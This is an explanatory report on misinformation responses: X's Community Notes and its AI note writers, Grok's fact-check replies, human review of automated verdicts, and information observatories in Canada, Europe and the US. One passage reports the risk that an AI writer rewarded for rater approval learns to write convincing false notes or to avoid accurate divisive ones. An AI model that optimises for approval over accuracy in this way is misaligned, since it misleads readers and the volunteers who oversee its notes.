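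Raters can also coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on X that refuted a story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine. X rated the note helpful within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account that posted the story, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and one other.

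According to X's own team, researchers who examined published notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. But that study came out in 2024, before X let AI systems write notes.

### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. An early Tow Center count, also in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

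For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of the early AI note writers and compared it with human writers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer skipped about 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and about another 7% because it had too little evidence. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Altogether, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

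Raters preferred the AI notes to the human notes, but how much they did varied with their politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, after adjustment for differences between raters and between notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher.

Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. An AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, whereas a person could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

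If both notes had an average support of 0.5, the scoring formula would give the one with 51 ratings a score of 0.5 × 51 / 60 = 0.43, so it could appear. The one with 22 ratings would score 0.5 × 22 / 31 = 0.35 and could not.

To remove this difference, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. The share reaching the display threshold was 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the rest. Raters therefore seem to like AI notes slightly more than human ones, and the lower display rate of AI notes is not good evidence that they are worse.

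But the higher ratings do not show that the AI notes were more accurate. Raters, who can give reasons for their ratings, more often credited the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language. When their ratings were less than fully favourable, they called the note incorrect in 24.0% of cases for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, which is not a significant difference. No expert checked the notes, so these figures reflect only the raters' opinions. The clearest complaint about the AI notes was that they were unnecessary (36.6%, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

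About 2.6% of the notes written by people linked to Grok as a source, so even some human notes may rely on research done by a machine.

### An AI writer trained on approval

X, which runs Community Notes, now also owns its largest AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how they built it and how it performed in June 2026. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Indicator had described the people behind the AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reported in October that X itself ran the six dominant accounts.

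The system begins with posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether something is true. One model predicts which of these posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research each selected post and draft up to three notes apiece, and other models reject drafts that raters probably won't like. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note is very likely to fail.

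X also rewards AI writers for approval through a daily quota, based on what it calls the hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Suppose 15 of a writer's 100 notes are rated helpful and 5 are rated not helpful. Its hit rate is 10% (15 minus 5, divided by 100). If it learns to write five popular notes in place of the five unpopular ones, its hit rate rises to 20% and its daily quota increases tenfold.

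This encourages good writing and saves volunteers' time, but it also trains the system to write notes that raters will approve. The system might learn to avoid accurate notes that divide people, or to write false ones that sound convincing. One safeguard that doesn't rely on approval is a model that compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. To support a note that a photograph is old, for example, the source must contain the same photograph. But the evaluation measures approvals, speed and views, not how often raters approve false notes.

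People still contribute notes that the machines miss. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had notes only from people and 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI notes, liked them and felt no need to write their own. But some people may never have seen the posts, or may have given up competing with the faster AI. The number of notes displayed per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier.

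X is also trying a closer collaboration. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note and people's feedback shapes it. The paper also cites a laboratory study in which people wrote notes and an AI criticised them. The notes improved most when the AI argued with the writer.

### Grok's answer and the crowd's note

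Many users ask Grok instead of waiting for a note, and Grok answers without human approval. In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren compared the two systems on posts that users asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts showed a note when the researchers collected the data, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

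Of the posts Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If those ratings are roughly right, people who doubt a post need confirmation about as often as correction. Community Notes can't provide confirmation, because X never displays notes that defend a post. X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. The two systems therefore broadly agreed about which posts needed correcting, but most of the posts Grok rated false had no displayed note.

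Grok's speed mainly helps the person who asks, because few other people see most of its replies. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that X had shown the median Grok reply only 44 times. Some replies spread widely, as the one about the Whitehall rally did. A displayed note appears directly below the post, where every later reader can see it.

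Grok and Community Notes mostly covered different posts. Bobek and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the posts on which people had called Grok received a note of any kind. The figure in *Fact-check?* was 15.6%, but the studies are hard to compare. Bobek and colleagues included people who wanted jokes, pictures or general information, and their study took place before AI writers joined Community Notes. When users had asked Grok to verify something, 10% of the posts in their study received a note.

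Bobek and colleagues found that posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note, after adjusting for popularity and other differences. X now uses such questions to choose posts for its AI writers, which may have changed this. In 86% of the cases in 2025 where a helpful note eventually appeared, users had asked Grok first. In the hours before the note appeared, Grok's unreviewed answer was often the only one available.

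### Publishing by precedent

X could shorten that wait by asking for less evidence before it displays a note. Laprevotte proposes a way to do this using X's past decisions as precedents.

For each note, the program would record eight numbers describing its support, its opposition and the spread of its raters across the political divide. It would publish a note if the evidence was at least as strong on all eight as the evidence for five notes X had already published. If a new note has more support and less opposition from both sides than five earlier notes had when X approved them, and at least as many raters of each kind, it would be inconsistent to hold it back just because the usual formula requires a larger total. The program would still block a note if a rejected note had evidence at least as strong, if total support was too low, or if one more strongly negative rating would change the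 result.

Laprevotte tested the new rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule would have published 75% of those, plus 35,945 that X had not. Publishing every note that either rule approved would raise the share published from 10.7% to 14.9%. When both rules approved a note, the new one was a median of 0.9 hours faster, which is useful but small compared with a wait of several hours.

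Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for everything X published. About a third of the added notes later failed the rule, once more ratings had come in. In simulated attacks, it was harder for a single account to suppress a note, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

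The test replayed old data, so it can't show how people would have reacted to seeing these notes sooner. The rule would also repeat any past mistakes about what counts as enough evidence. A precedent concerns only the pattern of ratings, so a note about vaccines could qualify because a note about football once qualified with weaker support, whether or not the claim about vaccines is true.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

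All these arrangements assume that people will notice when a machine is wrong. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite experiments in which people often accepted an AI system's wrong suggestions without checking them, and a study in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code. Besides this over-reliance, reviewers can make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right.

Let a be the machine's accuracy. Let c be the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Then:

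accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils, which means that:

c / s > a / (1 − a)

If the machine is right 70% of the time, a human reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely.

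In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment with a simulated detector, participants rejected 42.5% of the detector's wrong labels (c) and 21.1% of its right ones (s). They were only twice as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one, so they did slightly worse than the detector, which was 70% accurate. The table applies the same rates to other machines.

| Machine alone | After review by these participants |
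|---|---|
| 60% | 64% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 77% |

People would probably overrule a better machine less often, so the last rows are too pessimistic. The participants were also crowd workers judging short items, and a professional with access to the evidence should do much better. But the table shows that adding a person can make a good system worse. A reviewer who accepted everything would at least leave the 95% unchanged, but would not be providing real oversight.

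Tafur and Sarkar's participants at least did better with the detector than without it, but a team can do worse than either of its members. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time alone. When the person reviews the machine's verdicts, they change 15% of the right ones to wrong and correct only 30% of the wrong ones. The team is then right 74% of the time. This could happen if the person trusts the machine on subjects they know well and overrules it on subjects where the machine is more accurate.

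Better explanations may reduce over-reliance. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research in which explanations did so, but only when users could easily understand and verify them. Fact-checkers similarly told Warren and colleagues that a link to the decisive document is more useful than a confidence score. An organisation could also test its reviewers by secretly adding known errors to the work they review before publication and counting how many they catch. Such tests will become more important if Caulfield is right that fact-checkers will soon supervise large batches of automated checks.

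When there are too many verdicts to review, people can audit a random sample. If an auditor checks 300 verdicts and finds 15 mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. At 5%, a service that issued a million verdicts would have made about 50,000 mistakes. An audit can show whether a system is good enough to keep using, but somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes outside the sample.

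X doesn't assign notes to its volunteer raters or require them to open the sources. It asks them whether a note is helpful. Professional fact-checkers could audit a random sample of the AI notes that X has displayed, which would provide the missing evidence about how often raters approve false ones.

### Who pays and who answers for mistakes

Good review costs money, and platforms have been moving the cost onto other people. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US programme of paying outside organisations to fact-check posts on Facebook and Instagram. It replaced the programme with its own version of Community Notes, based on X's published algorithm. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

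According to Laprevotte, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported in March 2026 that Meta's version had published only 6% of proposed notes. Laprevotte also cites the Board's conclusion that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

Fact-checkers have been cutting staff, as the International Fact-Checking Network's survey found, although Meta's decision may not be the only reason. Their work is still in demand. According to Miller and colleagues, notes about already documented misinformation are twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for people, and Reuters in 7.7%, compared with 1.6%. Machine-written notes may therefore depend even more than volunteers' notes on professional reporting, which citations do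 not fund.

Independent note writers also have costs. Li and Bakker's budget for language models determined how many notes they could write. DiResta would have to pay X for access to some of the posts her system needs, and she complains about paying to correct "lies that other people get paid to post".

It is also harder to say who is responsible for a wrong note than for a wrong fact-check. Under the rules reproduced in *Facebook Community Notes*, contributors, "not Meta", decide what notes to write and how to rate them. Miller and colleagues say that users control which notes appear on X. But the companies choose the scoring method, the threshold and the kinds of note that can appear, and X also runs the system that writes about half of its notes. The writer, the raters or the company could be responsible for a mistake, and each can blame the others.

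X publishes its scoring code and data, which let outsiders such as Laprevotte, and Li and Bakker, study its system. Laprevotte describes Meta's system as closed-source, so outsiders are less likely to discover its mistakes. But openness doesn't give an injured person anyone to complain to. When the BMJ objected to a fact-check in 2021, it at least knew that Lead Stories had written it, though Lead Stories refused to change it.

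Raters on X also have limited time to correct a mistake, because a Community Note's status locks after two weeks. Contributors can still delete their own notes after that, but new ratings can't change the status. In 2021, PolitiFact withdrew its 2020 verdict on the Wuhan laboratory claim. Under X's present rules, raters could not have removed a Community Note from 2020 at that point.

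## Observatories that watch how information spreads

An observatory is a standing facility that collects and analyses data on how information spreads. Its staff track what is spreading, where, and through whom, without judging whether each item is true. They can start before anyone has complained, whereas fact-checkers, chatbots and Community Notes writers mostly start with a claim that somebody has already questioned.

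These questions matter because a falsehood can have an effect without convincing many people. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University measured this by tracking fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A fact-check could show that each story was false, but it could not measure how many people searched for it.

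Sharing patterns are only an indirect sign of whether a story is true, though, so an observatory's alert is a reason to check the story but doesn't establish that it is false.

### Different institutions with the same name

Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, run by McGill University and the University of Toronto, collects posts from social media. So does the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) gathers reports from fact-checking organisations. The International Observatory on Information and Democracy reviews published research and doesn't monitor posts.

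| What it gathers | Example | How often it reports | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and accounts | Media Ecosystem Observatory | Weekly during elections | Early signs of a rumour or a coordinated campaign |
| Fact-checkers' findings | EDMO | Weekly and monthly | A comparison of falsehoods across countries |
| Published studies | International Observatory on Information and Democracy | Every few years | Advice to governments on what research supports |

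Only an observatory that collects posts could detect a rumour that no fact-checker has noticed. Some projects both collect posts and check them. *eMonitor+*, a set of tools from the United Nations Development Programme, operates in four countries and has mapped more than two million pieces of online content. Fact-checkers have used it to check more than 10,000 publications, or roughly one for every 200 items mapped. Most of the other items probably didn't need checking, but somebody still had to choose which ones did.

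### Hoaxy and the loss of Twitter's data

Indiana's observatory began with Twitter, which used to let researchers collect public posts cheaply and in bulk. By 2016 the observatory held more than 70 billion posts, according to *OSoMe* (2016), and offered tools for people who couldn't write their own software.

One of its best-known tools was Hoaxy, which tracked links to dubious stories and to fact-checks. To build it, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016, *Hoaxy*) started with a published list of 71 fake-news sites, removed known satirical ones by hand, and added six fact-checking sites. A program read each site's existing stories and then looked for new ones every two hours. Another program collected tweets that linked to any of the sites.

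Hoaxy did no fact-checking of its own and relied on other people's judgements about which sites were unreliable, but it could show patterns of sharing across many stories, which a check of a single story could not. Between October 2015 and January 2016, Shao and colleagues found about 1.29 million tweets linking to the fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to the fact-checking sites. People who shared the fake-news sites posted an average of 7.5 of these tweets, compared with two for people who shared fact-checks. A small number of very active accounts did much of the promotion.

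Shao and colleagues also measured how far tweets of fact-checks lagged behind tweets of false stories. They slid one series of tweet counts along the other until the rises and falls matched best, which happened at a lag of about 13 hours. Because the totals mix many unrelated stories, this lag doesn't show how long a typical false story went unanswered. The collection program also crashed twice, leaving gaps in the data that make the estimate even rougher.

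Hoaxy later supported *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018), a study of the 2016 American election. Hoaxy gathered every tweet that linked to a story in its collection, not just a sample. That level of access did not last. *Twitter is removing free API access and no one is excited* (Smalley, February 2023) reported that Twitter was ending free use of its API, the channel through which outside programs request data. Researchers had used the API to find viral posts and map disinformation networks quickly.

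Bellingcat's *Hoaxy*, a guide for online investigators, reports that after this change the tool's users needed a paid subscription to search X and could see only the previous seven days of posts. An investigator who heard about a rumour two weeks late could no longer trace its beginning. Another of the Indiana observatory's tools covers Bluesky and Mastodon, according to beSpacific's *OSoMeNet*. Both platforms are easier to study than X, but far fewer people use them.

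### How the Canadian system works

Canada's observatory covers several platforms at once. Pehlivan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, describe how they built it.

The system begins with a list of 5,515 people and organisations, with 13,721 accounts between them. It includes about 2,000 politicians, 1,200 political influencers and 860 news outlets, along with government bodies, civil society groups, and state actors and media from the United States, Russia, India and China. Influencers must have at least 10,000 followers on TikTok or X, or 5,000 on other platforms, have at least twice as many followers as accounts they follow, and post mainly about politics. People decide what counts as political. They also left out municipal politicians from towns of fewer than 100,000 residents.

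Programs then collect the accounts' posts. The method depends on what each platform allows:

| Platform | Method | How often |
|---|---|---|
| X | The team's own scraper, a program that copies data from the site | "Bi-weekly" |
| TikTok | Scraper | Weekly |
| Instagram | Meta's CrowdTangle tool until August 2024, then a scraper | Daily, then weekly |
| Facebook | CrowdTangle until August 2024 | Paused after that |
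| YouTube | Official API | Frequently |
| Bluesky | Official API | Not stated |

The platforms organise their data differently. YouTube separates a video's title from its description, while TikTok puts all the text in one field. The system copies this text into a common field so that researchers can search every platform together. It also attaches what the team knows about the author, such as party and province. It records when it collected each post, because a post may have 100 likes after an hour and 10,000 after a week.

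To find posts that make similar points in different words, a language model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. If each list has been scaled to a length of 1, the calculation is simple:

similarity = (first number in A × first number in B) + (second number in A × second number in B) + ...

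Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose "Voting machines are switching ballots" becomes (0.8, 0.6), "Election computers changed my vote" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a post about hockey becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The similarity between the two voting posts is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the similarity between the first post and the hockey post is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A search for the first post would therefore find the second, although they share hardly any words.

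The search could also return "Officials deny that machines are switching ballots", which is about the same subject but rejects the claim, so a person has to read the results before concluding that a rumour is spreading. The system stores links to pictures and videos but not the files themselves, so a fake video with a dull caption would be hard to find.

Researchers can explore the results through dashboards that chart posts and engagement over time, or through a simpler website for partner organisations. Other programs group posts into topics, and people decide what the groups mean.

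Researchers can use this work to answer questions that fact-checks can't. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to a new law, the Online News Act. The observatory had been collecting Facebook data since early 2022, so Pehlivan and colleagues could compare activity before and after the ban. Engagement with news outlets' Facebook pages fell about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, and nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months. People in political groups got around the ban by posting screenshots of articles. Links to misinformation in those groups declined, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

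### Three days behind

Pehlivan and colleagues call their collection "almost real-time (d-3)", which apparently means the data are about three days old. With a weekly crawl, a post can be seven days old before the system collects it.

Rumours spread much faster than that. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026), in *Friends as Sensors*, cite a simulation based on 10.5 million tweets about false claims in the 2020 American election. In the model, removing a claim within 30 minutes reduced its total spread by about 94%, and removing it after four hours reduced the spread by 56%. According to Nakov and colleagues, some viral claims reach half their spread within ten minutes, which leaves even less time to act. An alert about such a rumour after three days would mostly help people who study it later.

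An observatory can get earlier warnings by watching well-connected accounts. Angermaier and colleagues use the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Suppose one popular person has four friends who know nobody else. The five people average 1.6 friends each. Four of them have a friend with four friends, and the popular person's friends have one each, so their friends average (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.4. Asking random people to name a friend is therefore an easy way to find well-connected people.

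Angermaier and colleagues compared about 27 million tweets from random users with 31 million from accounts those users had retweeted, which they call sensors. When both groups shared a link to a news outlet that NewsGuard had rated, the sensors shared it first 67% of the time, with a median lead of 70 minutes. The lead was about the same for reliable and unreliable outlets, so sensors can show what is about to spread, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

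Canada's list already favours prominent accounts, so it may have a similar advantage. But a 70-minute lead does not help a system that collects the post three days later.

Observatories are better suited to campaigns that last for weeks. In April 2026, the Media Ecosystem Observatory identified 20 inauthentic YouTube channels with nearly 40 million views between them. The channels used AI-generated videos to promote Alberta's secession from Canada and its annexation by the United States. Researchers analysed 4,474 videos, documented how the channels coordinated, and published their findings. The channels came down after reports by the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, and another news outlet. A fact-checker could have rejected claims in individual videos without discovering that the 20 channels were working together.

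### Pooling fact-checks across Europe

EDMO finds out what is spreading by asking fact-checkers. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates its fact-checking activities, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that EDMO sends a monthly questionnaire to 55 organisations covering every EU country and Norway. The organisations reply with numbers and descriptions of the disinformation they found in the previous month. EDMO's staff analyse the replies and decide what to include in a brief.

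The brief published on 20 October 2026 covered September, so a story from the start of that month was seven weeks old by then. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) listed five false stories as the most widely circulated in Europe. One used misleading material about immigrant women supposedly queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam, and another used AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. A fact-checker in Portugal who sees such a list may recognise a rumour that has just arrived from the Netherlands, and can reuse a colleague's work.

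The list depends on what fact-checkers noticed. A falsehood that spread mainly in a country with few fact-checkers, or in private messages, could be missing. A change from one month to the next might also reflect which organisations replied.

EDMO interprets its findings as well as collecting them. In the October brief, it describes a "de facto alliance" between hostile foreign actors and domestic extremists, and predicts more disinformation about immigrants and Muslims the following month. The next brief, EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026), did focus on anti-immigration and Islamophobic claims about protests in France. This is only modest evidence that EDMO can forecast disinformation, because the protests had begun before it published its prediction, and it also judged the outcome.

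EDMO now also publishes a Weekly Pulse, which reduces the delay. Its monthly digest can be more careful than the brief. When officials suggested that a single mastermind was behind unrest across Europe, EDMO's *The Factory of Discord* (2026) urged caution about who was responsible. Fact-checkers can show that a video is false much more easily than they can show who ordered it.

On 29 September 2026, the EU's European Centre for Democratic Resilience began piloting a platform for outside organisations, to which EDMO will contribute, according to EDMO's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026).

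### Models from climate science and physics

The International Observatory on Information and Democracy is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Panels of researchers assess existing studies and summarise them for governments. The Observatory published its first report in January 2025, after more than a year of work and a review of over 3,000 sources.

The observatory's founders had planned to do more than review published papers. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Observatory on Information and Democracy* (2022), a feasibility study, proposed a rating agency that would analyse technology companies' algorithms and judge whether they complied with democratic principles. The study postponed the agency because researchers did not have enough money or access to data. Researchers can review published papers without a platform's permission, but a review can't fill gaps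 left by data that nobody could get.

*A CERN Model for Studying the Information Environment* (Wanless and Shapiro, 2022) proposes sharing the cost of collecting and processing data through an institute for research on information. It would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly pay for equipment that no university could afford. The institute would have professional engineers, common tools, and training for researchers and policymakers.

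They argued that the existing system was wasteful. Funders usually pay for individual projects, so each team builds its own data-collection software, often with students who have little engineering experience. The team then moves on, and another builds much the same thing. Under the proposal, democratic governments would contribute annually according to the size of their economies. Technology companies could give money through an endowment and observe the governing council, but not control it. Having many member states would also protect the institute if one of them became authoritarian and tried to misuse it.

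By November 2022, Princeton University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had begun work on shared infrastructure, with foundations and Microsoft paying for the early stages. They hoped to launch tools the following autumn. Wanless and Shapiro wrote that the institute still needed at least one democracy to champion it, and no group of governments appears to have founded it since. The waste they described has continued. The Canadian team had to write its own scraper for X, and paused its Facebook collection partly because building one for that site would have taken too long.

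The comparison with CERN has limits. Physicists agreed on many basic principles before they built large accelerators, whereas researchers who study information still disagree about definitions, as Wanless and Shapiro acknowledge. Unlike physicists, these researchers also depend on companies that can cut off access to what they study. Shared engineers would save money, but they couldn't collect data that a platform refused to release.

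### From an alert to the public

Canada has gone furthest in writing down what should happen after someone detects a problem. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Information Incident Response Protocol* (2024) sets out the steps for a group of organisations that the Media Ecosystem Observatory coordinates. An incident commander assesses a possible threat within one business day. If the threat seems serious, the commander assembles a team, and the network notifies the public within two to three business days. Research updates follow over one to four weeks, and a final report within five weeks. A small panel reviews each update within one working day.

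Phillips and Chan (2025), in *Monitoring & responding to information ecosystem incidents*, describe how the observatory used a version of this process during the 2025 federal election. Researchers noticed AI-generated advertisements, mostly on Facebook, that imitated news sites and led to cryptocurrency scams. They first classed the incident as minor because the aim seemed to be financial. As the vote approached, the advertisements grew more numerous and political, and some included long fake videos with CBC branding. The researchers raised the incident to moderate, met with specialists within 24 hours, and published their first findings in three days.

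The automated system apparently did little to find these advertisements. Pehlivan and colleagues do not list Facebook among the platforms they followed during the election, and the response team had to bring in people who knew how to collect Facebook data. The observatory also has staff who read social media and a tipline for the public, both of which can be faster than a weekly crawl.

A medical rumour would test more of the process. Suppose a post falsely says that Canada has recalled a common blood-pressure drug. A pharmacist could report it through the tipline the same day. The commander would consider how fast it was spreading and how much harm it could do, and might class it as moderate because some patients could stop taking their medicine. Somebody would then have to ask the drug regulator whether there had been a recall, and a doctor would have to explain the danger of stopping suddenly.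 The table shows which parts of this process exist.

| Connection | State |
|---|---|
| From a spreading post to the observatory | Exists through staff, tips and automated collection, but automated data arrive days late |
| From the observatory to researchers | Exists, with a list of experts on information incidents |
| From the observatory to journalists | Exists, with mailing lists and contacts for interviews |
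| From the observatory to a doctor or other scientist who can judge the claim | Possible case by case, but the protocol guarantees no answer within hours |
| From the observatory to the platform | Informal, and may depend on publicity |
| From a verdict to the people who saw the false post | Proposed, for example in Aïmeur and colleagues' idea of notifying users |
| Between observatories in different countries, through shared tools | Mostly proposed |

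For the drug rumour, a phone call to the regulator and a reporter on Monday would help more than a thorough report three weeks later. The protocol's longer timetable suits campaigns like the one on YouTube, where working out who is involved takes time.

The Government of Canada has a separate process for elections. Its *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* allows a group of senior public servants to tell the public about a threat to the integrity of a general election. An independent observatory can set a lower threshold for its warnings because they don't carry the authority of the state.

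An alert can also do harm by drawing attention to a rumour that few people had seen. Phillips and Chan's process allows a public response only if the response's expected value outweighs that risk. Judging this requires forecasting how far the rumour would have spread on its own, which nobody can do reliably.

### Who controls the data

Critics can reasonably question how useful an observatory is when platforms can cut off its data. Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, which ended the Canadian team's Facebook collection and forced it to write a scraper for Instagram. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, keeps data inside a secure environment, so the team can't combine them with posts from other platforms. TikTok's official research API excludes data from Canada. Phillips and Chan concede that near-real-time awareness through automated collection is "nearly impossible" unless regulation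 gives researchers more access.

European law goes further, because Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for some non-public data. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so the law is little help to a team studying a Canadian election. Vetted access also requires affiliation with a research organisation, which excludes many monitoring groups.

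For *Ctrl-F-Resist*, Steffen and Mihaljević (2026) interviewed 15 people from 12 German civil society organisations that monitor the far right online. The interviewees still did most of their work manually. They mainly wanted better search tools, including for audio and video, and many distrusted software that classifies posts automatically, because a wrong label could damage their credibility or a legal case. Such organisations rarely benefit from the legal exemptions that help universities collect data.

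The Media Ecosystem Observatory responds to platform restrictions with what it calls unpermissioned research, collecting public material whether or not the platform agrees. This prevents companies from vetoing studies of themselves. However, a change to a website can suddenly break a scraper, and a scraper can collect only what the site displays.

Researchers outside a platform can't answer some questions about it. In the months before the 2024 American election, Angermaier and colleagues found that sensors' tweets linking to right-leaning outlets became about 2.5 times as visible, while the visibility of those linking to left-leaning outlets did not change significantly. X might have altered its algorithm, or right-wing users might have become more enthusiastic, but the researchers could not tell which without data that X holds.

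### Whom to watch, and who pays

Choosing which accounts to track means judging who matters. The Canadian system misses a rumour that starts among unknown users until a listed account repeats it. The usual defence is that attention is distributed very unequally. According to Phillips and Chan, 10% of the accounts in Canada's online ecosystem produce 90% of the conversation. The team has also begun collecting posts by keyword and hashtag during major events, and keeps them separate because they are noisier.

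The Media Ecosystem Observatory surveys at least 1,500 Canadians every month, which can pick up stories that the list misses, such as those people heard in private chats. But if 1% of the population had heard a rumour, only about 15 of 1,500 respondents would know about it, and the survey would miss the rumour unless a question covered it.

Watching prominent accounts also reduces the threat to privacy. Politicians and broadcasters expect scrutiny, and Pehlivan and colleagues avoid private posts and personal communications. Keyword searches are harder to defend because they collect posts from ordinary people who happened to use a hashtag. Even with public figures, the observatory keeps posts that they may later delete. Researchers need those records to study campaigns that delete their posts to avoid detection, but someone who regrets a post may reasonably object to its being kept.

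It is harder to say whether a government could use an observatory against its critics. In June 2023, the Canadian government announced the details of a $5.5 million investment in the research network, according to a note released by the Foreign Interference Commission (2024). In a presentation to the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, the Canadian Digital Media Research Network (2024) listed "alignment" between the office's needs and the network's activities as a goal. This may mean only that the network wanted its research to be useful, but a network that monitors political speech with government money should expect people to ask who sets its priorities. EDMO, which receives EU funding, has a similar problem when it warns about political forces hostile to the EU.

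Publishing data and methods is the best available answer to charges of bias, because opponents can then check whether an observatory treats both sides alike. The Canadian protocol also requires the commander to record why an incident did not qualify for a response. Outsiders could use those records to check whether similar conduct by different parties led to similar decisions.

Governments can also attack observatories or stop supporting them. Jackson says that the United States may have dismantled much of its own capacity to monitor influence operations. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed a three-year-old lawsuit that had accused disinformation researchers of censorship. Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, argues that the suit had itself succeeded in suppressing speech by then. Masnick firmly opposes such suits, but three years of litigation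 would be a heavy burden for most research groups, even if they won. The Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report* (2026) mentions researchers being targeted for their work and a difficult funding environment.

Short grants especially damage this kind of research. An observatory that closes for a year can't later collect posts that have since disappeared, and it loses the kind of baseline that made the study of Meta's news ban possible. The annual contributions from several countries that Wanless and Shapiro propose would help, and would make it harder for one hostile government to shut the research down.

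### Whether monitoring reduces harm

There is little evidence that observatories reduce harm. Wanless and Shapiro wrote in 2022 that little was known about how to measure the effects of disinformation or whether the main countermeasures worked. The simulation with the 30-minute removals doesn't fill that gap, because it assumes somebody has already found the false claim, judged it correctly and persuaded the platform to act.

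The Alberta case is more encouraging because the channels disappeared after an investigation led to publicity. But viewers had already watched the videos nearly 40 million times. Nobody has shown how many people changed their minds about secession, or whether the channels' operators opened new ones.

Monitoring can also correct exaggerated fears, a benefit that a count of removed accounts would not measure. In autumn 2026, a story spread that Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres had wiped out the Kremlin's bots. The Media Ecosystem Observatory examined the claim in its report "A Striking Lack of Evidence". An ordinary fact-checker would struggle to test such a claim without data on how accounts behaved before and after the strikes.

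An observatory could directly test whether its alerts reduce harm from less serious incidents. It could alert journalists to a randomly chosen half of these incidents, delay alerts about the rest for a few days, and compare how far the rumours spread and how many survey respondents believed them. It would need many incidents to detect a modest effect. It also could not ethically withhold a warning about something like the drug recall, so the test would provide the least evidence about the most important alerts.
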